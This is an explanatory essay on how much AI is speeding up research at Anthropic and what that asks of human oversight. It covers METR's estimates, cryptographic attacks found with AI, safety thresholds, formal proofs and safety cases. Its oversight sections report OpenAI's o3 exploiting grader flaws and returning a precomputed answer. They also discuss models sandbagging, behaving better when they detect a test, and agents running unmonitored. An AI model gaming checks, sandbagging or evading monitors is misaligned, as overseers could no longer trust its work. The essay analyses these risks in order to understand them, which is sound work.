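The best evidence of how much AI has sped up research comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and about 15 interviews with staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic's models are now improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

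*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, combines these two figures, without any separate measurement, to conclude that AI itself is progressing 1.7 times as fast. Since speed-ups multiply, one way to get this number is to take 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, for which the same calculation gives 1.2 or 2.4.

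A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress requires a much larger one in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in steps:

1. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve by more than twice its old pace for the total to double. Cotra suggests about 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 after allowing for uncertainty.
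2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may have to be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at a factor of about 12. The match is striking, but such reports have a poor record. A May review by METR (2026) found an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized Anthropic for publishing a fourfold estimate without explaining what staff were asked or how long they spent answering.

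Counting code avoids relying on opinions, but it treats every line as equally useful. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) calculates in a July note that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, this increase implies a speed-up of √8, or about 2.8, from coding agents alone. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, however, the amount of useful code rose only fourfold and the speed-up is 2.

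A controlled experiment would be better than either, but such experiments are getting harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its trial of AI coding tools had become unreliable because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small.

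The estimates look inconsistent partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What the figure describes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR, July | A researcher's output, counting only help with code | 2.8 |
| METR, November | Progress in Anthropic's models, from all causes | About 2 |
| Lifland and colleagues | The part of that progress due to AI | 1.7 |
| Cotra | Research labour needed to double progress | 4 to 9, perhaps 10 |
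| Anthropic's staff | Their own work | About 12 |

METR's estimate of a doubling is the most important number in the table, but it is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models.

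Outsiders can't easily resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help its competitors.

The estimate does not depend on METR alone, though. Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of that statement to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. The two organisations therefore disagreed mainly about how to describe a number close to two.

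It still surprised people who study the subject. Under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had a less than 4% chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A result this unlikely under the model is a reason to check the measurement and to revise the model, as the project did when it moved its forecast for automated researchers to 2027.

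Even a correct measurement may not apply to all of AI research, let alone to other sciences. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress recently sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR's benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, so they show little about whether models are getting better at choosing a research question.

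### Brains or computers?

Some of the acceleration may come from more computing power rather than from AI's ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the finished models, does not explain the acceleration. But laboratories also need computing power to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably added a great deal of this second kind.

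The argument uses a formula of Greenblatt's, in which

**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45**

If AI makes researchers twice as productive and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. The researchers then have more ideas than they can test, so the company has a strong incentive to double its experiment compute too. If it does, progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. If the same split applies to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, then AI's own work accounts for 44% of the total acceleration and the extra compute for 36%.

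The calculation assumes that a company can buy as much compute as it wants at a steady price. If the price rose, or if experiments had to use chips meant for paying customers, Anthropic would have added less compute and AI's share of the gain would be higher. Without AI, the extra computers would have had fewer experiments worth running, so one could reasonably credit AI with both parts of the gain. Crediting AI this way doesn't help a company that can't get the computers.

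A stricter version of the argument holds that ideas can't replace experiments at all, in which case the bottleneck formula applies. If experiments take up half the time, software progress can at most double in speed without more compute, even with infinitely fast researchers. Greenblatt's formula has no such ceiling, and under it researchers working ten times as fast would make progress about 3.5 times as fast on the same computers.

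Cotra's figures allow a rough comparison of the two. If METR is right that software is improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, the speedup has already passed the strict ceiling of two. Anthropic may have added experiment compute, as Tadepalli believes, or it may be learning more from each experiment, as better research taste would allow. Experiments may also take up less than half of the time.

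The main reply to the compute argument is that METR looked for bottlenecks and found none obvious enough to prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is useful evidence because METR saw the internal data, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR's finding is also compatible with Tadepalli's view, since a company that can keep buying computers won't run short of them. If Tadepalli is right, a rule limiting computing power for experiments would slow AI research even after AI had taken over all the thinking.

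## What each tier demands of human oversight

A company can buy more computers to test AI's ideas, but finding more people who can judge the results is much harder. Some tiers need more of this judgment than others. Routine experiments need little, but AI can run more of them than people have time to check. A new technique is often easy to test, but nobody can take it back once other people know how it works. There may be no agreed way to test a new theory, and even if a computer has verified every step, people may not understand what they have learned from it.

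### Too many experiments to check

Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, reads about 1,500 papers and runs about 42,000 lines of code in one session. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025, *Kosmos*) had independent scientists check 102 statements from its reports, and 79% were accurate. Accuracy was about 86% for statements based on data analysis, but 58% for those that combined several findings into an interpretation. If a conclusion depends on five data analyses, each with an independent 86% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 47%.

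*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) examined an earlier system that writes a machine-learning paper for $6 to $15. Coding errors stopped 42% of its experiments, but this did little harm because a supervisor can easily see that a result is missing. Some of the experiments that finished gave misleading results, which was a bigger problem.

Agents sometimes cheat as well. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in 0.7% of its attempts at one set of tasks. On RE-Bench, where the model could read the scoring program, it did so in 30% of attempts. In one case o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but instead it found and returned the answer the grader had already computed.

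These systems are old, and current agents may well make fewer mistakes per experiment, but they also run many more experiments. If a laboratory goes from 100 experiments a month with 10% wrong to 5,000 with 1% wrong, its wrong results rise from ten a month to 50. If its staff have time to repeat 100 of the 5,000, on average they will find one error and miss 49, and there is a 37% chance they will find none. Spot checks like this are a good way to estimate how often the AI is wrong, but they leave nearly all the errors in place.

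Another AI could check everything, but it could miss errors that come from misconceptions it shares. A reviewer that caught 90% of the errors would cut the 50 to five. If half of the errors came from a shared misconception, it would catch 90% of only the other half, and 27 or 28 would remain. Adding a second reviewer of the same kind would hardly help, and ScientistTwo's review scores have the same problem.

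Companies already use AI to review more than experiments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from Claude models. As with other AI reviewers, any mistakes Claude reports are more useful than a report that it found none.

Supervisors can judge the work better if they see the code and the records of every run, not just the finished paper. If an agent tried 20 versions of an experiment and reported only the one that worked, the paper may contain no errors, and supervisors could learn about the other 19 only from the records.

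### Techniques that work as weapons

For a new technique, the supervisor also has to consider who might use it. Cryptography became the clearest example in 2026, because attackers can use a method for breaking a code as soon as it exists.

In July, Anthropic published two such methods. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the attack works only if some rounds are missing. Neither result affected any system in use.

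The attack on HAWK is easier to check than the one on AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. The AES result speeds up an attack that is still far too slow to run. If an attack used to take 2^100 steps and now takes 2^95, it is 32 times as fast, but nobody can run either version and compare the times. Checking the claim takes a proof, and experts still have to make sure that the proof is about the right claim.

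The easiest attacks to check are also the easiest to misuse, since the program that proves the attack works can carry it out. A partial solution is to demonstrate the attack without revealing it. A referee could create a new key, choose a message and ask the company to forge a signature for it. If the forgery is valid, the referee knows that the company has a method but not what it is. This doesn't work for attacks that are too slow to run.

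The findings made public in December were more serious. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing the methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

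| Announced in 2026 | What it affects | What the company released |
|---|---|---|
| July 28, Anthropic | HAWK and shortened AES, neither in a production system | A description of both attacks |
| November 30, Anthropic | Certain lattice-based schemes, but only with an astronomically powerful quantum computer | Papers |
| December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | The fact that weaknesses exist, but no methods |

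All these findings concern ways to break codes, so the decision to publish seems to have depended on who was using the codes rather than on the kind of discovery. That is sensible, but someone must then work out the consequences before release, which is harder for a technique with many possible uses. For example, a new method in number theory might look harmless until someone applies it to encryption.

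### Is it better to look for weaknesses?

The weaknesses do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and should also withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore plan to move their systems to the new methods by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended. Keeping the weaknesses secret gives everyone more time to switch.

It doesn't buy complete safety, because attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them later, as EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) explains. The quantum computing researcher Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. Data is at risk if

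**x + y > z**

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long it takes to change systems, and z is how long it will be before attackers can break the old one. If a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs three years to change systems, the old encryption has to last 23 years. Publishing an attack could reduce z to almost nothing. Changing systems faster reduces y, but it does nothing for records that someone has already copied.

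Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts the case for caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people trust today's systems because experts have spent decades trying to break them in public. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories, so slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop an adversary from finding the same weakness. (She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.)

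The strength of this argument depends on how far behind the adversaries are. Finding a weakness six months before they would gives defenders six months to prepare, but finding it ten years early creates a secret that someone could steal and that protects nobody for most of that time. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, which suggests that the gap between leading laboratories is short. This is weaker evidence about adversaries without a comparable model, though they could steal one.

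Restricting the methods also has a drawback that follows from Goldwasser's argument. Outside cryptographers can't check the December findings or look for similar weaknesses in systems that the two companies didn't examine, so everyone else has to rely on the judgement of those companies and the government.

A company can also restrict the model instead of its discoveries. In September OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but at first let only trusted testers use its strongest cybersecurity abilities. This covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which a decision about a single paper can't do. However, it also keeps those abilities from defenders who aren't among the trusted testers.

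### Thresholds for automated AI research

Thresholds like the one for cybersecurity come from the companies' safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would require stronger precautions. The frameworks also cover AI that automates AI research, which could speed up the arrival of every other dangerous ability. The table gives the thresholds from the versions in force in 2025 and the tier each mainly refers to.

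| Framework | Threshold | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower level | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | Mostly routine experiments |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Routine experiments and some techniques |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Techniques |
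| Google DeepMind, automation level | AI can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a similar cost | Routine experiments and techniques |

None of these thresholds requires a paradigm-level theory. That seems right, because AI could speed up AI research enormously through better training methods, without a new concept of intelligence.

A speed threshold can imply a tier without specifying one. In the earlier example of a 100-week project, doing the routine work instantly makes research only 2.5 times as fast, so AI would also have to speed up the invention of techniques to reach OpenAI's factor of five. AI that does only routine work could cross a threshold of two. Real projects may divide their time differently, so the speed alone isn't enough to infer the tier.

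Measuring progress towards a threshold is also difficult. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, examined Anthropic's case that the risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Models were already scoring near the maximum on the company's tests, so the case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

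Anthropic later changed its threshold for automated AI research when it replaced its whole framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February, and it revised the threshold again in August. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and notes that the company can change the contents at any time. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a test that every model passes is useless as a threshold. But if a company can move a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't treat the threshold as a firm limit.

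Even with a fixed threshold, people may disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning is supposed to give people time to prepare, yet nearly four months after July 15, Anthropic and METR still disagreed about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

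### What a Lean check leaves to people

Proofs look much easier to supervise, because once the Lean kernel accepts one, a supervisor doesn't have to trust the AI or even read its argument.

The supervisor does have to read the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose somebody writes the statement in Lean and forgets the word "positive". An AI could then disprove it in one line with

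**0³ + 1³ = 1³**

Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but the result would have nothing to do with Fermat's theorem. A mistake in a definition can be harder to see. If a definition's conditions contradict each other, no object satisfies it, and every theorem about such objects is trivially true because none exist.

For famous problems, checking that the formal statement matches the intended claim is manageable. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, using definitions that mathematicians had checked long before the proof appeared, so experts could confirm the statement without reading the proof. For the attack on AES, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* warns that a Lean proof is only as good as the wording of its theorem, which often takes a human expert to check. These experts would also have to agree on what counts as one step of an attack and how much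 memory the attacker has.

A paradigm-level theory would make this work harder, since it brings its own concepts. If Galois had sent the Paris academy a Lean file in 1830, the referees would have known that his theorems about groups were correct. They would still have had to work out what a group was, why they should care, and whether he had chosen the right definition, with no earlier one to compare it with. The further a theory departs from its field's existing ideas, the more of the checking people have to do themselves.

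In physics, Lean could verify that a prediction follows from a theory's assumptions, but it can't verify that the assumptions describe the world. Newton's laws imply that Mercury's orbit drifts by a certain amount, and a proof of that would be correct even though the orbit actually drifts by a different amount.

### Why understanding matters for oversight

One could argue that once a machine has checked a theorem, it is sentimental to insist that a person understand it too. Most people who use encryption have never read a proof in number theory, and engineers rely on theorems they couldn't prove.

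But somebody has usually understood the proof and can notice what else follows from it, as two outside mathematicians did with OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication. Their extra result was harmless, but a long proof that nobody has read might also contain a faster way to break a cipher, and a Lean check would not reveal it. A supervisor deciding whether a proof is safe to publish therefore needs some understanding of its methods.

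Understanding also helps people notice when a correct theorem isn't the one they wanted. The researchers who noticed the mismatch between OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes proofs had to understand both.

Mathematicians began writing rules about this before the autumn's results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) grew out of a September 2025 conference at Leiden University. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology convened the working group, which published the text on June 2. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

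The working group starts from the idea that a proof gives the highest degree of certainty that a conclusion is true and explains why it is true. The group worries that AI threatens both functions. AI can write plausible arguments that are wrong, and the same can happen in formal proofs when somebody has to translate between a human concept and a computer's version of it. The group also fears that mathematicians will choose questions because AI can answer them easily rather than because experts think they matter.

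Its main recommendations for research are these:

- Authors should disclose the tools and computing power they used.
- Human authors keep sole responsibility for the correctness of the argument and for citing earlier work.
- Credit belongs to people and should not go to automated systems.
- Results should appear in peer-reviewed publications, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement.
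- Mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central arguments that AI produced.

Several of the famous results of late 2026 don't meet these standards. Alpöge released the Riemann proof without a readable paper. Anthropic's paper on invariant subspaces is signed by Claude, which contradicts the recommendation on credit. The declaration does not bind companies, and the working group acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in their decisions.

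The rule on responsibility also needs interpretation. An author can't personally vouch for the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but can vouch for the few lines that state the theorem and rely on Lean to check the rest. Formal proof therefore lets an author take responsibility for correctness without understanding the argument. But a proof checker can't detect whether an idea came from someone else's paper, so it couldn't have caught the missing citation that Xie found in OpenAI's manuscript on matrix multiplication.

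Requiring a human description would slow publication, perhaps by years for the hardest proofs. The working group accepts this kind of delay and suggests that mathematicians consider whether preserving their values is worth it. The case for waiting is fairly good in pure mathematics, where hardly anyone needs the answer by a certain date. It would be much weaker for a proof that a widely used cipher is insecure, though there might be other reasons not to publish that.

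### Will safety research keep up?

If AI speeds up whatever work people can check, it may speed up research that makes AI more capable before research that makes it safe. A developer can run a benchmark to find out whether a new training method works. It is much harder to find out whether a model would behave well in an untested situation, especially if the model can detect when it is being tested.

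The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a careful version of this argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He divides alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, by how easily people can evaluate it. Some of it raises a measurable score, much as capability research does. Some is ordinary experimental science, whose predictions can be checked. Conceptual work is the hardest to evaluate because experts disagree about what good work looks like. An example is working out which kinds of argument should convince us that a very capable AI is safe.

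The difficulty isn't only that researchers lack good tests. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but no single success shows that it will never do something else. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, the most we can conclude, with 95% confidence, is that

**its failure rate is below about 3/n**

So 300 clean tests rule out a failure rate above 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, and at that rate a model that does a million tasks a day would still fail 100 times a day. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the model behaves better whenever it detects a test, no number of clean results will be enough to rule out a higher failure rate in real use.

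A small difference in how much AI speeds up capability and safety research can matter a lot. Suppose a dangerous ability is 36 months away and the research needed to handle it will take 24, which leaves a year to spare. Now suppose AI makes capability research twice as fast and safety research 1.2 times as fast. The ability then arrives after 18 months and the safety research takes 20, so the safety research finishes two months too late.

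The best direct evidence comes from METR's test of whether models can design new evaluations of AI systems, because this is a safety task. Models lagged on it even when they could already do much longer tasks that a program could check. The latest models are on the borderline of METR's standard, so the lag may be short, and it could come from depth rather than the difficulty of checking.

One reply to the argument is that people can recognise good safety research without producing it. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, then at OpenAI, argued in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI's help. This is true of much experimental work but more doubtful for conceptual work, where experienced reviewers still reach opposite conclusions.

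Another reply is that much safety research is easy to check. If AI finds a prompt that makes a model misbehave, anyone can enter it and see the result. AI could therefore greatly speed up the search for faults, even if it does little to show that none remain. Carlsmith also hopes that progress on the measurable parts of alignment will produce better tools for judging the conceptual parts.

Capability research may be losing some of its advantage too. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their November update that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. As models reach the top of existing benchmarks, developers also have to judge work that no program can score. This would narrow the gap between the two fields, but mostly by making capability harder to measure, which is a problem for anyone who relies on capability thresholds.

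The argument looks right about the direction of the gap, but the size is uncertain. Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up safety research the way METR measured progress in Anthropic's models, and such a measurement would help settle the question more than another argument would. Companies could also change the gap by giving safety researchers more staff and computing power.

### How a safety case expires

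The gap matters because some current arguments that AI is safe depend on what it can't yet do. Such an argument is called a safety case if it gives evidence for each claim that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic's August report contains one about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside commentary, says the report analyzes misalignment more formally than it analyzes automated research.

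In its case, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harmful things unnoticed. It later claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. One danger it considers is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could. A model that sandbagged on safety research might leave no trace except slow progress, which people would expect anyway in a field where success is hard to measure.

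A simplified version of the case multiplies three probabilities:

**risk = c × m × u**

Here c is the chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe, m is the chance that it would try to, and u is the chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Suppose c is 1%, m is 10% and u is 50%. The risk is then 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If a new model raises c to 50% while its alignment and the safeguards stay the same, the risk becomes 50 times as high, at 2.5%, or 1 in 40.

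This is why the reasons for a low estimate matter as much as the estimate. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

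Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, not the kind of data METR used to measure the company's research speed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers did see examples that the public version left out, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also discusses one instance from Anthropic's report in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted.

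An argument based on models' limited capability needs an expiry date, which may come quickly in this case. Anthropic's report covers models up to July 15, and METR published its review of the section on automated research nearly four months later, on November 5. METR's latest estimate is that the length of task AI can complete doubles in about that time, so the models under review were probably already well behind the trend when the review came out.

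A tier is a more useful expiry condition for a safety case than a date. While AI does only routine experiments, it works with known methods, so supervisors can list most of the ways it might cause harm and watch for them. Once AI can reliably invent techniques, it may find ways to cause harm or avoid detection that aren't on anybody's list. A safety case that depends on the list should lapse at that point, whatever the model's record so far. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem in its report, listing as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

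Once a company can no longer argue that its models are too limited to be dangerous, it has to rely on evidence that they are aligned or that its safeguards work. It needs this evidence before the new model is in use, and AI may be slowest to speed up the kind of research that produces it.
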